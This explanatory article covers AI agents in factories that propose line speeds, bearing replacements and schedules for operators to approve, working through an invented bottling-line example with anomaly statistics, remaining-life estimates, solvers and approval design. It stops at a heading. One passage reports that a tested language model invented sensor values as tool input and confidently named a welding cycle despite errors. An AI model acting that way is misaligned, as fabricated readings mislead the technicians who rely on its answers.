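# AI agents that propose line speeds, part replacements and production schedules for factory operators to approve

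## What does an AI agent do in a factory control loop, and where does the operator come in?

In a factory control loop, sensors measure a machine, a controller compares the measurements with a target, and motors and valves automatically correct the difference. Some manufacturers now add AI agents on top of this loop that read the same sensor data and propose changes such as a slower line, an earlier part replacement or a different order of jobs. In most installations so far, a person decides whether to act on the proposals.

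In an invented example, the gearbox that drives a bottling line's conveyor reaches 74 °C at 2:10 p.m., nine degrees above its usual temperature at that load. An agent running on a small computer in the control cabinet proposes, on the operator's screen, slowing the line from 200 to 170 bottles a minute now and replacing a gearbox bearing at 8 p.m., after the day's last order. The proposal shows the readings behind it and the output the plant would lose. The operator walks over, listens to the gearbox, checks the order list and accepts the lower speed. She passes the bearing replacement to the maintenance lead because it needs a technician and a spare part, and she can't book either. If she had rejected the proposal or been away on her break, the line would have kept running at 200 bottles a minute.

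### The layers of factory control

NIST, the US standards institute, describes control loops in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment. A sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which compares it with a target value, called the setpoint, and sends a command to an actuator such as a motor or a valve. The process responds, and the sensor measures again. The conveyor's speed is controlled by one of these loops, which has a setpoint of 200 bottles a minute and doesn't involve AI.

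The computer that holds the speed is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged machine with a fixed program. It reads its inputs, runs the program, sets its outputs and repeats, typically within milliseconds. The level above is supervisory software, called SCADA or DCS depending on the type, which operators use to monitor and control many PLCs at once. It works more slowly. In one layout that NIST describes, a control centre collects data from its field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or every 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints when needed. Production and maintenance planning is the next level up and works on a scale of hours to weeks.

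Engineers commonly number these layers with the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries, lists uses of AI at each level. The time scales below come partly from the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary of the standard for linking factory and business systems.

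| Purdue level | What is there | Typical time scale | Uses of AI, according to CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Continuous | Source of data for models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Milliseconds | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervisory systems, operators' screens | Seconds to minutes | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Production management, data archives | Minutes to days | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
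| 4–5 | Business systems | Days to months | Workflow planning, including language models and agents |

Control level numbers are not fully standard. ISA-95 puts sensors at level 1 and PLCs at level 2, so it is worth asking whether a supplier's "level 2 agent" works beside the operator's screen or beside the machine controller.

The agent on the bottling line belongs at Purdue levels 2 and 3. It reads data from the levels below and sends down at most a new setpoint. It normally leaves levels 0 and 1 alone, along with the interlocks, the fixed rules that stop a machine when a dangerous condition arises. Even *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes rebuilding industrial control around AI, calls direct real-time control by AI "a proposition fraught with risk" and leaves the actuators under deterministic logic.

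Language-model agents, in which a large language model interprets the situation and calls other software tools, are also too slow for the fast loops. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) use the model as a planner that suggests setpoints or operating modes while conventional controllers keep running the process. They consider it suitable for decisions that can take tens of seconds, but not where the plant must react in milliseconds. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar division, with planning agents at the production-management level, equipment agents one level below, and PLCs doing the repetitive work. Both designs place language models lower in the plant than is usual today; CISA finds them mostly at levels 4 and 5, often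 working on exported plant data.

### What "edge" means and why plants want it

An edge agent runs on or near the plant's own equipment. NIST uses "edge" more broadly, for computing anywhere along the path between the source of the data and the cloud. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) lists hardware ranging from industrial controllers without a graphics processor to small private data centres. Plants usually care that the computer is on their own site.

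Speed is the obvious argument for running the model locally. In *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge*, Boadu, Kyei and colleagues (2026) timed a small fault-detection model and got a decision in 0.09 milliseconds locally, against 23.1 milliseconds for a round trip to the cloud. Their test is weak evidence about a real factory, because the sensor readings were synthetic and the "edge" gateway was itself a rented server in an Amazon data centre, which probably made the trip to the cloud shorter than it would be from a shop floor.

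The difference hardly matters for a proposal that waits for a person, because an operator who takes two minutes to read the screen will not notice 23 milliseconds. In *Agentic AI in OT*, Krans and Idzikowski (2026) contrast camera inspection of products, where delay matters, with analysis of historical data, which can wait.

A better argument for a local agent is that it can keep reading sensors and making proposals when the internet connection drops. A plant that runs at night cannot always get the connection repaired quickly. Boadu and colleagues designed their system to work offline but left testing it without a connection for later. They did find that the plant sent only 7.2 kilobytes per 200 readings instead of 63.6, because the gateway forwarded only alerts and summaries.

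Secrecy is another reason to run an agent on site, because line speeds, recipes and fault histories show a competitor how a plant makes its product and how well. *Measurement-Driven Sub-Network Selection for On-Premise Retrieval-Augmented Factory Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from machine manuals and camera images and runs entirely on site, so neither the documents nor the pictures leave the plant. However, cloud providers offer the strongest models, and Vyas and colleagues expect weaker reasoning from a local model at the same cost. They also think slow supervisory decisions can easily tolerate the cloud's delay, so a plant that only wants proposals can use either a cloud or a local model, depending mostly on its concerns about outages and confidentiality.

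### Four degrees of authority

Where the software runs does not settle how much it may do. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea machines, published a scale from full human control to full computer control. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a page of the Society of Petroleum Engineers' wiki, gives a revised version with eight steps. For a factory agent, four degrees are enough:

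- The AI informs. The screen shows that the gearbox is nine degrees too warm, and the operator works out what to do about it.
- The AI proposes and the operator enters the change. The screen suggests 170 bottles a minute, and the operator types 170 into the supervisory system.
- The AI proposes and the system carries out what the operator approves. The operator presses "accept", and the software sends 170 to the PLC.
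- The AI acts within limits and the operator can stop it. The software may set any speed between 160 and 200 and reports what it has done.

Only in the last case does the plant run the AI in closed-loop mode, where its output changes the process without approval of each change. The others are advisory mode. (Control engineers also call any loop with feedback "closed". The PLC that holds the conveyor's speed runs a closed loop in their sense, with or without AI.)

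The largest step on this list is the move to closed-loop mode, because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. On PetroWiki's scale, the computer acts "if human approves" at one level and "unless human disapproves" at the next. Suppose the operator is at the far end of the hall clearing a jam. If the system needs her approval, the line stays at 200 and the gearbox keeps heating. If the system can act unless she objects, it slows the line, even if that is the wrong decision.

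To carry out approved changes, the agent also needs a route back into the control system, and many plants have deliberately kept that route closed. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, recommends a second data channel through which outside software can read plant data without affecting the existing controls. A companion recommendation, NE 178, describes how outside software can send requests back to the control system. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, built a prototype for a single water tank. An outside application sends a request to shut off the water supply. One server checks the application's identity and permissions, then identifies the valve. Another server finds the switch for that valve, confirms that the plant is ready, and reads the water level. It rejects the request if the level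 is below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum.

That sequence doesn't include an operator. According to Pakala and Diedrich, under NE 178 plants should automate acceptance and avoid human intervention where they can. A plant that wants a person to approve each change therefore has to add that step to the automatic checks.

When an agent's proposals need approval, the operator becomes part of a control loop. A bottling line, for example, then has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the programmable logic controller (PLC) holds the line speed. In the outer loop, the agent reads the gearbox temperature and proposes a new speed, the operator accepts it, and the PLC receives the new setpoint. The agent then reads the temperature again to check whether the gearbox has cooled. The outer loop can run no faster than the operator responds. If she takes twenty minutes,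 the gearbox runs at the old speed for that time, and she approves a proposal based on twenty-minute-old readings. The operator is also part of the loop, though less visibly, when the AI only provides information. NIST classifies a monitoring system with no connection from sensor to actuator as operational technology with a human in the loop, because someone is supposed to act on what it reports.

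### Adviser or agent?

Not everyone would call the software on the bottling line an agent. In BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), Russ Ford, who heads projects and automation solutions at the equipment maker Honeywell, reserves the term for systems that execute actions. He argues that a system that only makes recommendations "is an adviser, not an agent", and that suppliers who relabel ordinary analytics as agents are "agentwashing". CISA similarly describes AI agents as software that can initiate autonomous actions.

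Researchers tend to use the word "agent" more loosely. In *Agentic Industrial AI* (2026), a brochure from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, Philipp Hertweck describes an agent that perceives, decides, acts and then evaluates the result, and he counts "proposing actions" as acting. In *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues sort industrial agents into five levels of capability. They call software an agent even at the lowest level, where it looks up documents, summarises data and runs calculations while people make the final decisions. Krans and Idzikowski report that today's "agentic" deployments mostly monitor equipment and flag problems for an operator to decide on. Hardly any of those would meet Ford's definition.

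Ford has a point about relabelling, but permission to act is an awkward test of whether software is an agent, because a plant can grant or withdraw it without changing the software. By that test, the bottling software would go from adviser to agent as soon as the plant manager let it set the line speed. Hertweck's cycle gives a more useful test. Software that proposes 170 bottles a minute, monitors the gearbox and then revises its proposal passes, even if a person approves every change. A temperature alarm fails because it takes no account of what happened after it last went off. A buyer still needs to know which of the four degrees of authority a product has, because the word "agent" doesn't specify it.

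### Line speeds, part replacements and schedules

How much authority the agent should have depends largely on the kind of change. A new line speed reaches the PLC within seconds, although the gearbox may take half an hour to cool. It is also the easiest change to undo, because the operator can enter the old setpoint, but that does not reverse any damage already done. If the filler and the labelling machine no longer keep pace with each other, the line can spoil many bottles before anyone restores the old speed.

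A part replacement takes effect hours, days or weeks after someone approves it, and the maintenance lead usually makes the decision. NIST notes that plants often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Until the technician opens the gearbox, cancelling takes little more than a phone call. After that, the plant has lost the production time, and if it discards a sound bearing, it also loses the bearing's remaining useful life, the time it would have worked before failing. In CISA's fictional example of an AI that monitors an industrial generator, the goal is 30 days' warning of a failure, and CISA lists premature replacement as the risk. Rejecting a proposal can be just as irreversible, because the maintenance lead can't go back and accept it once the bearing has seized.

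Planners or shift supervisors are responsible for schedules. The Fraunhofer brochure describes an agent in a German project called KARL that takes production plans from the company's business software and drafts shift plans for supervisors. Such a plan is easy to change while it exists only on a screen, but gets harder to reverse as people rearrange their weekends and material arrives at the machines. A mistake in it can also cause problems on lines that had none.

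One kind of proposal often creates the need for another. At 2:10 p.m., the operator on the bottling line accepted a proposal to slow the line by 30 bottles a minute. By 8 p.m., that leaves the plant 10,500 bottles short. The planner, who never saw the proposal, then has to choose between making up the bottles in overtime and sending out an incomplete order.

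## How do sensor readings become a proposal an operator can accept?

The proposal to slow the bottling line and replace a gearbox bearing starts with a vibration sensor bolted to the gearbox. Bearings are monitored because they fail often. They account for 40% to 90% of failures in rotating machinery, according to *Progressive Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026). Software samples the sensor's signal, cleans it and reduces it to a few numbers. It then checks whether those numbers are unusual, identifies the likely fault, estimates how long the bearing will last, compares possible responses and writes a proposal. The bottling line and its readings below are fictional.

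### From vibration to a few numbers

Each time a ball in the bearing rolls over a damaged spot, it makes a small knock that causes the surrounding metal to vibrate. A temperature sensor can report once a minute, but measuring such short knocks takes thousands of readings a second, because a digital recording captures only frequencies up to half its sampling rate. *Benchmarking Model Compression Techniques Across Heterogeneous Edge Platforms* (Oliveira, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) used test-rig recordings with 51,200 readings a second per sensor, enough for frequencies up to 25.6 kHz.

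Cleaning removes readings that would cause errors in later steps, such as those from a machine that is still starting up. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the wear of cutting tools from vibration. It keeps 50,000 consecutive readings from the steady part of each cut and leaves out the moments when the tool enters and leaves the metal. The bottling agent also needs the line speed for each reading, because a slower gearbox usually vibrates less. Without the speed, the agent could mistake the drop in vibration for a recovery once the operator slows the line to 170 bottles a minute.

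The software then summarises each batch of readings as a few numbers, called features. The root mean square (RMS) measures how strong the vibration is overall, and kurtosis measures how spiky it is:

RMS = √(mean of x²)

kurtosis = mean of (x − x̄)⁴ ÷ [mean of (x − x̄)²]²

Here x is a single reading and x̄ is the average. Random vibration has a kurtosis of about 3, and knocks raise it. Early damage often raises the kurtosis while the RMS has barely changed. Later the knocks run together, and the kurtosis can fall again even as the RMS rises, so relying on either number alone is risky.

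A Fourier transform splits the signal into its frequencies. This helps to locate the damage because, at a given shaft speed, knocks from the outer ring, the inner ring and the balls repeat at different rates. Oliveira and colleagues gave their fault classifier the strength of each frequency instead of the raw signal. This made the input much smaller and the faults easier to tell apart.

### Is the reading unusual?

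A z-score measures how far a reading lies from the average of some reference period, in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the reference average and σ the standard deviation. In the first month after technicians fitted the bearing, the RMS averaged 1.20 g at 200 bottles a minute, with a standard deviation of 0.10 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). At 2 p.m. today it is 1.60 g, which gives a z-score of 4. A common rule is to flag anything beyond 3.

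Even if healthy readings followed a normal distribution, that rule would flag about one in 370 of them. A system that tests one reading a minute would flag a healthy bearing about four times a day. Waiting for several unusual readings in a row removes most of these false alarms but also delays real warnings.

The interquartile-range test uses quartiles instead of the average. A quarter of the reference readings lie below Q1 and three quarters below Q3, and the test flags a reading if

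x < Q1 − 1.5 × IQR or x > Q3 + 1.5 × IQR, where IQR = Q3 − Q1

On the bottling line, Q1 is 1.13 g and Q3 is 1.27 g, so the upper limit is 1.48 g and the 2 p.m. reading is well above it. This test can catch later faults that a z-score would miss, because a few wild readings in the reference period inflate σ but hardly move the quartiles.

Both tests can miss slow wear if the reference period moves forward each day. Suppose the software compares each day's reading with the previous 30 days, and wear raises the reading by the same amount every day. The reference average rises too, and the standard deviation grows. Apart from noise, the z-score never exceeds about 1.8, no matter how fast the bearing is wearing, and the interquartile-range test doesn't flag the wear either. A fixed reference from when the bearing was new solves this, as long as someone resets it after each replacement.

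### The fault and the remaining life

An anomaly test shows only that something has changed. To name the fault, plants use a classifier, a model trained on examples of known faults. Garavagno, Ragusa and colleagues (2026), in *BearingNAS*, built one small enough to run inside the vibration sensor's chip. It processes 512 readings at a time, which cover about 43 milliseconds, or slightly more than one turn of the shaft. It distinguishes a healthy bearing from nine kinds of damage, and on a standard laboratory dataset it was right 99.5% of the time.

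A plant should not expect that figure, because Garavagno and colleagues trained the model on the earlier part of each recording and tested it on the later part, so it was never tested on an unfamiliar bearing. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, 2025) argue that a model can pass such a test by recognising the individual bearing instead of the fault. They cite four studies in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60% once researchers separated the training and test data more strictly. In their own tests, the same trained models did worse on unfamiliar bearings than on familiar ones. In a factory, every replacement bearing is unfamiliar to the model. Vieira and colleagues say that training on more bearings helps more than collecting more readings.

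The next step is to estimate the remaining useful life. The simplest method fits a straight line to recent readings and extends it until it reaches a limit:

remaining life = (L − y) / b

where L is the limit, y is the current value on the fitted line and b is the slope. On the bottling line, the nine hourly readings from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. rise by 0.05 g an hour to 1.60 g. With a limit of 2.00 g, the bearing has 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 hours left, until 10 p.m.

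Nine readings don't determine a slope exactly. Its standard error is

s_b = s / √(sum of (t − t̄)²)

where s is the typical scatter of the readings around the line, t is the time of each reading and t̄ is the average time. With a scatter of 0.08 g, the standard error is about 0.01 g an hour. Allowing two standard errors either way, the slope lies between 0.03 and 0.07, and the bearing reaches its limit between about 7:40 p.m. and 3:20 a.m. The last order finishes at 8 p.m., so at full speed the bearing might not make it. That is why the agent proposes slowing the line as well as replacing the part.

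The band is also lopsided, with more than five hours on the late side of 10 p.m. and just over two on the early side, so "10 p.m., give or take four hours" would be misleading. It is probably too narrow as well, because it doesn't account for the chance that wear speeds up, as it often does in damaged bearings, or for the fact that the 2.00 g limit is a judgement rather than an exact threshold. Once the line slows down, the old slope no longer applies.

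### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alerts when failures are rare. Take 1,000 machine-weeks, which a plant with 20 machines accumulates in 50 weeks, and suppose that 10 of them precede a failure. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- 10 × 90% = 9 real alerts
- 990 × 5% ≈ 50 false alerts

That makes about 59 alerts, of which 9 (15%) are real, and one failure comes without warning. In general,

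share of alerts that are real = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

where p is the share of weeks that precede a failure, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of these that the detector catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of the other weeks that it wrongly flags.

The detector's accuracy would not reveal the problem. It is right in about 95% of weeks, but one that never raised an alert would be right in 99%. Vieira and colleagues reject accuracy as a measure of fault detectors partly for this reason, and also because it treats missed failures and false alarms as equally bad.

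The maintenance lead at this plant gets slightly more than one alert a week, but only one every five or six weeks is real. Approving a part replacement on every alert would prevent nine failures a year but also replace about 50 bearings that were not close to failing. That saves money only if a breakdown costs more than roughly 6.5 times as much as a planned replacement. Rejecting every alert would be correct 85% of the time but would allow nine avoidable breakdowns a year.

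An alert like this justifies an inspection rather than a new bearing. If a technician's check confirms 90% of the real faults and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms, about 13 of the 59 alerts remain, and 8 of those (62%) are real. The check also adds roughly one missed failure. It has to use different evidence from the detector's, because a technician who studies the same vibration chart is likely to repeat the detector's mistakes. On the bottling line, the technician can use the gearbox's temperature and the sound the operator hears.

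A plant rarely knows its own figures for this calculation. Once a technician has replaced a bearing, nobody can observe whether the old one would have failed. Unless someone examines the old bearing and records its condition, the plant will count every replacement as a prevented breakdown.

### ProdLine CoPilot: from a question to a choice of plans

Once the agent has a fault diagnosis and an estimate of the part's remaining life, it can compare responses. The bottling line could keep running at 200 bottles a minute, slow down until 8 p.m. or stop for repairs now. Each option affects output, wear and overtime differently, and comparing them requires data on orders, stock and staffing as well as sensor readings.

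The software company Databricks has built a demonstration of this step called ProdLine CoPilot. Khelghati's *Agents for production lines* describes a case where a filling machine stops at 9:14 a.m. The line manager wants to know whether the shift can still meet its target, and whether running the line faster afterwards would be cheaper than paying for overtime. An orchestrator, which is a language model that takes questions in plain language, loads the latest data on machines, events, schedule, stock, quality and limits. It then passes the question to one of eight specialist agents.

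| Specialist | Task | Main calculations or data |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime Analyst | Finds the cause of a stop and its effect on other machines | Event and sensor records |
| Quality Specialist | Checks fill, labels and weight; suggests holding or releasing product | Control charts, risk score |
| Supply Chain Advisor | Estimates when labels, film and other supplies will run out | Consumption rates |
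| OEE Coach | Explains lost output (OEE is overall equipment effectiveness) | Ranking of losses |
| Schedule Optimizer | Compares recovery plans | Numerical optimisation |
| Maintenance Predictor | Flags anomalies and estimates remaining life | Z-score, interquartile range, trends |
| Strategic Advisor | Suggests longer-term improvements | Trends over several shifts |
| Shift Briefing | Prepares handovers between shifts | Summaries |

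Khelghati favors several specialist agents, arguing that a single general agent oversimplifies or loses focus. The Downtime Analyst, for example, never has to read the stock tables.

The specialists use ordinary numerical programs for the calculations. For the stopped filler, the main program uses mixed-integer linear programming, which finds the best plan when some choices are all-or-nothing, such as an overtime shift, and others can take any value, such as a speed. Another program plans for variation in how well the line runs, and a third simulates the rest of the production run, for example 1,000 times, to estimate early, middle and late finishing times. The remaining-life program extrapolates a trend, much like the calculation for the bottling line. The anomaly detector uses rolling windows, so it could miss steady wear, as described above.

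Every plan must follow a stored table of each line's permitted speeds, cleaning times, changeover rules and overtime policy. Editing the table changes the plans without changing the software, which makes it easy to add a line or a plant. But a wrong speed limit in the table goes into every plan, and the solver cannot detect the error.

Three people approve the results. The line manager decides on recovery plans, which cover speed, overtime and schedule. The quality lead decides whether to hold or release product, and the maintenance lead decides what work to do and when. The 2:10 p.m. proposal on the bottling line would therefore go to two of them but not to the operator, who has no approval role in ProdLine.

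ProdLine runs on data from a simulator, and Khelghati gives no results from a working plant. The demonstration covers analysis and recommendation but does not yet write drafts back to plant systems. Khelghati plans to add draft maintenance work orders, pre-filled quality reports and draft schedule changes, each for a person to approve. In the summary, Khelghati also promises that every decision is traceable from end to end, but storing each recommendation with its inputs, assumptions, approver and outcome is also future work.

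### Why solvers do the arithmetic

In ProdLine, the language model interprets the manager's question and picks the program that can answer it, and the program does the calculations. Other systems divide the work the same way. *COOPA* (2026), a system for planning problems, has a dispatcher whose instructions include "No internal reasoning, solver code, or calculations." GridCompanion, an assistant for power-grid control rooms described by Fraunhofer IOSB, uses a locally hosted language model to choose analysis tools, set their inputs and explain the results. It cannot switch anything or change a setpoint.

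Language models read numbers poorly when they arrive as a raw stream. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research on tokenisation, the step that cuts text into pieces before a model processes it. Tokenisation can split a sensor value into fragments, and the model then loses track of how large the number is. The survey *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026) also lists understanding numerical signals as an open problem, and notes that an agent with good tools must still interpret their output.

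This argument is weaker for the calculations in a proposal, because a strong current model can do them, usually by writing and running a short program. A better reason to use a solver is that it gives the same answer for the same inputs, so an engineer can rerun last Tuesday's plan and find out why it recommended overtime. A solver can often also prove that no better plan exists within the given limits.

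A solver can find the best answer to a problem that doesn't match the plant, so somebody has to translate the plant's situation into variables, limits and a goal. Language models increasingly do this. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) distinguishes systems in which the model writes a problem for a standard solver from those in which it writes the search method itself. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) describes agents that turn a planner's description into a mathematical problem and then into code. Joschka Kersting of Fraunhofer IOSB cautions that the quality of the result depends heavily on how clearly people state their requirements, and that unspoken knowledge is hard to capture. If everyone on the bottling line knows that the labelling machine jams below 160 bottles a minute, nobody may think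 to mention it, and the solver may recommend 150.

*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) tests a more restrictive design. Engineers build the scheduling problem in advance, and the agent can change it only through fixed tools, for instance by shifting the balance between even workloads and a stable schedule. This prevents the agent from breaking the underlying model, but it also can't handle requests that the tools don't cover. That seems a good trade-off for speed and overtime proposals, which recur in much the same form.

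An agent can make errors when it calls monitoring tools and combines their results. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) from the University of Michigan and General Motors gave six language models access to a working system that monitors welding tools, and asked them questions such as which of eight welding cycles showed the most tool wear. The models scored between 39% and 100%, although a short script could answer every question exactly. In an audit of 72 attempts, all 15 failures came from how the models gathered and combined the results, and none came from the monitoring tools.

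In nine of those failures, the model loaded all eight cycles before reading any of them. The tools kept only the last cycle in memory, so the model got readings only for that one and answered with the first cycle on the list. Another model invented sensor values as input to a tool that takes no input, received error messages and named a cycle anyway. The wrong cycle number is the more dangerous result, because a technician has no reason to doubt it. Ajenifujah and colleagues easily fixed the problem by making the weakest model call one tool at a time, which raised its score from 25 correct answers out of 60 to 60 out of 60. They recommend recording every tool call and the value it returned, so that people can trace a doubtful answer.

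Writing the final text of a proposal may be the step that least needs a language model. Chen and colleagues give their model a fixed record instead of the raw vibration signal. The record contains the wear level, the classifier's confidence, a second classifier's result, a flag for human review, a code for the recommended action and the trends of the five most influential features. In a blind comparison, experienced machining engineers preferred the model's reports to those from a fill-in template. But a better template closed most of the gap, so most of the benefit came from choosing and ordering the evidence. A template also can't invent a reading, so a good one could work well for a plant that proposes the same few changes every week.

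### What runs on site and what runs in the cloud

The vibration steps can run on very small hardware. Oliveira and colleagues trained a tiny network to imitate a larger fault classifier, reducing the size from 1.2 megabytes to 13.5 kilobytes. The F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, fell from 94.8% to 91.2%. The tiny network ran in 52 milliseconds on one microcontroller and 1.1 seconds on a small Arduino board. *Triplet Feature Fusion for Equipment Anomaly Prediction* (2026) combines a forecasting model of about 133,000 parameters with a classifier of under 3 megabytes, and the two fit together on an edge controller without a graphics processor.

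If a sensor processes its own signal and sends only a diagnosis, the person approving the proposal has nothing to check that diagnosis against. The chip that Garavagno and colleagues used computes a diagnosis in 0.6 seconds and needs to send only that, instead of 12,000 readings a second. This greatly reduces data traffic, but the maintenance lead sees only the words "inner ring fault". A sensible compromise is to save a few seconds of the raw signal whenever the chip reports a fault.

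Language models need more time and power. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) found none that could answer in under 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, though the most accurate took only 312 milliseconds for a short classification task. Longer answers take much longer. The factory assistant in *Measurement-Driven Sub-Network Selection for On-Premise Retrieval-Augmented Factory Agents* needed about 20 seconds per question on a small computer with a graphics processor, 77 seconds on an industrial controller and more than two minutes on an Arduino. After training, it picked the right tool for all 40 test questions but remained unreliable at reasoning in several steps and long chains of tool calls, which a proposal like the one at 2:10 p.m. requires.

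Narrower jobs suit these models better. *ARID* (2026) extracts structured data from maintenance work orders on a small edge computer that draws 12.5 watts. An agent could use that data to find out how often a gearbox has needed repairs. Larger industrial computers can run more capable agents. Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated one in December that works entirely offline on an industrial PC and can open only the files and systems its task requires. However, that agent writes PLC code, and the demonstration did not include maintenance or speed proposals.

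For most plants, it makes sense to keep sampling, anomaly tests and fault diagnosis on site, because the data is bulky and a lost connection would otherwise leave the machine unwatched. Scheduling can run elsewhere, because it depends on orders and stock levels that are usually in the company's business systems. Fraunhofer IOSB's Teuken4OPC project similarly runs time-critical and security-critical functions on the shop floor and language models in a data centre. ProdLine sends even its sensor data to Databricks' cloud platform, where it arrives within seconds.

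### What a proposal must contain

The operator can't redo these calculations beside a running line, so the proposal has to give her enough information to judge it in a minute or two by comparing it with what she can see and hear.

| Content | On the bottling line |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Vibration up from 1.20 to 1.60 g since 6 a.m. at constant speed; gearbox at 74 °C, nine degrees above usual |
| Alternatives | Stay at 200 bottles a minute until 8 p.m.; stop and replace the bearing now |
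| Expected effects | 10,500 fewer bottles by 8 p.m.; gearbox cooler within about half an hour |
| Uncertainty | At full speed, limit reached between 7:40 p.m. and 3:20 a.m.; no readings from this bearing at 170 |
| Expiry time | 2:40 p.m. |
| Way to undo it | Enter 200 again; cancel the replacement before the technician opens the gearbox |

The evidence for a proposal should be readings and charts, with a link to the calculation behind each conclusion. In GridCompanion, operators can inspect every tool call, its inputs and its results. They can also open the documents the agent used, which matters because a search can return the wrong passage. Kersting warns that an agent may then give a plausible but incorrect answer, such as a temperature limit from a different gearbox's manual.

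A proposal should include alternatives, so the operator can compare options instead of only approving or rejecting one, and it should name any limit that ruled an option out. An operator who sees only "slow to 170" can't tell whether the agent considered stopping the line, or whether the overtime limit excluded a better plan.

A proposal's statement of uncertainty should include the detector's track record as well as the time band. "Nine of the last 59 alerts of this kind were real" is far more useful to a maintenance lead than "90% confidence", which many people would read as a 90% chance that the bearing is failing. If a plant has never examined the bearings it replaced, it can't calculate this track record, and the proposal should state that.

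The proposal has an expiry time because its evidence goes out of date. By 2:40 p.m., half an hour of running at full speed has used up part of the bearing's remaining life, and the order list may have changed. The software should then withdraw or recalculate the proposal, and a late approval should not take effect without a new check.

Knowing how to undo a proposal matters most for the bearing replacement, which is much harder to reverse than the speed change. The maintenance lead needs to know the latest time to cancel it and what the technician should inspect before removing anything.

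## How are output, machine wear and overtime weighed against each other?

The operator slowed the bottling line at 2:10 p.m., giving up 10,500 bottles to keep the gearbox cooler and reduce the chance of a breakdown before 8 p.m. An agent can propose that trade-off only if somebody has entered the value of a bottle and the costs of a breakdown and an hour of overtime. The software then searches for the combination of line speed, replacement time and overtime with the lowest total cost.

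### The decision as an optimisation

For one line with one worn part, the cost of a plan is roughly

cost = m × U + p(v, t) × B + R + w × h

The agent chooses the line speed v, the replacement time t and the hours of overtime h. U is the number of cases the plant fails to make by the due date, and m is the margin on each. The probability of a breakdown, p, depends on the speed and on how long the old part stays in. B is the cost of a breakdown, R the cost of the part, and w the cost of an hour of overtime for the whole crew. The plan also has to respect some limits:

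- The speed stays within the range the line can run at.
- Overtime stays within the plant's rules and the law.
- The replacement happens while a technician is on duty.
- The cases made, plus U, add up to at least the cases ordered.

Because of the last limit, the software can't leave cases in an order unmade without adding m to the cost for each one.

A replacement at 3 p.m. either happens or doesn't, so the solver uses mixed-integer programming. It first allows impossible plans, such as 40% of a replacement, because that version is easy to solve and no real plan can cost less than its solution. It then fixes one choice, once to yes and once to no, and calculates a new lower limit on cost for each branch. If a branch's limit is higher than the cost of a complete plan already found, the solver drops the whole branch. *Energy-Aware Integrated Proactive Maintenance Planning and Production Scheduling*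 (Li, Pangborn and Kovalenko, 2026) describes a problem with 168 yes-or-no choices about whether to service each of seven machines in each of 24 hours. A laptop found the plan in about 1.2 seconds.

The breakdown term needs another method because nobody knows when the bearing will fail. In scenario sampling, the software draws many possible versions of the shift at random. The bearing might last until midnight while the labelling machine jams twice, or it might seize at 6:30 p.m. The software calculates what each plan would cost in every version and picks the plan with the lowest average. ProdLine CoPilot uses 1,000 scenarios. If a breakdown costs 20,000 euros and has a 4% chance, 1,000 scenarios put its average cost at 800 euros, give or take about 125. More scenarios would narrow that margin but wouldn't correct any error in the 4% estimate.

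### How speed wears out a bearing

To fill in p(v, t), the agent needs to know how speed affects wear. For rolling bearings, engineers use a standard formula:

L = 1,000,000 / (60 × n) × (C / P)³

L is the number of hours that 90% of a large group of identical bearings will survive, n is the speed in turns per minute, P is the load, and C is the manufacturer's load rating. The exponent is 3 for ball bearings and 10/3 for roller bearings.

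At 10% more speed and the same load, a ball bearing lasts 1/1.1 = 0.91 times as long, or 9% fewer hours. It still makes the same number of turns, so the line produces the same number of bottles over the bearing's life. If the load also rises by 10%, the bearing lasts 1/1.1⁴ = 0.68 times as long, or 32% fewer hours, and the line produces about 25% fewer bottles over that life. Slowing a line down therefore always makes a part last more hours, but it raises the part's lifetime output only if the load falls too.

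Slowing the bottling line from 200 to 170 bottles a minute at constant load would extend the bearing's remaining running time by about 18%. The earliest likely time for it to reach its limit would move from 7:40 p.m. to about 8:40 p.m., which is after the last order. These estimates are rough, because the formula describes fatigue in sound bearings and this one is already damaged.

How long an individual bearing lasts can also differ greatly from what the formula predicts. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists three test bearings. The one with the lowest speed and heaviest load lasted 158 minutes, the one with the middle speed and load lasted 339 minutes, and the one with the highest speed and lightest load lasted 114 minutes. By the formula, the third should have lasted about 50% longer than the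 first.

### Three ways to catch up

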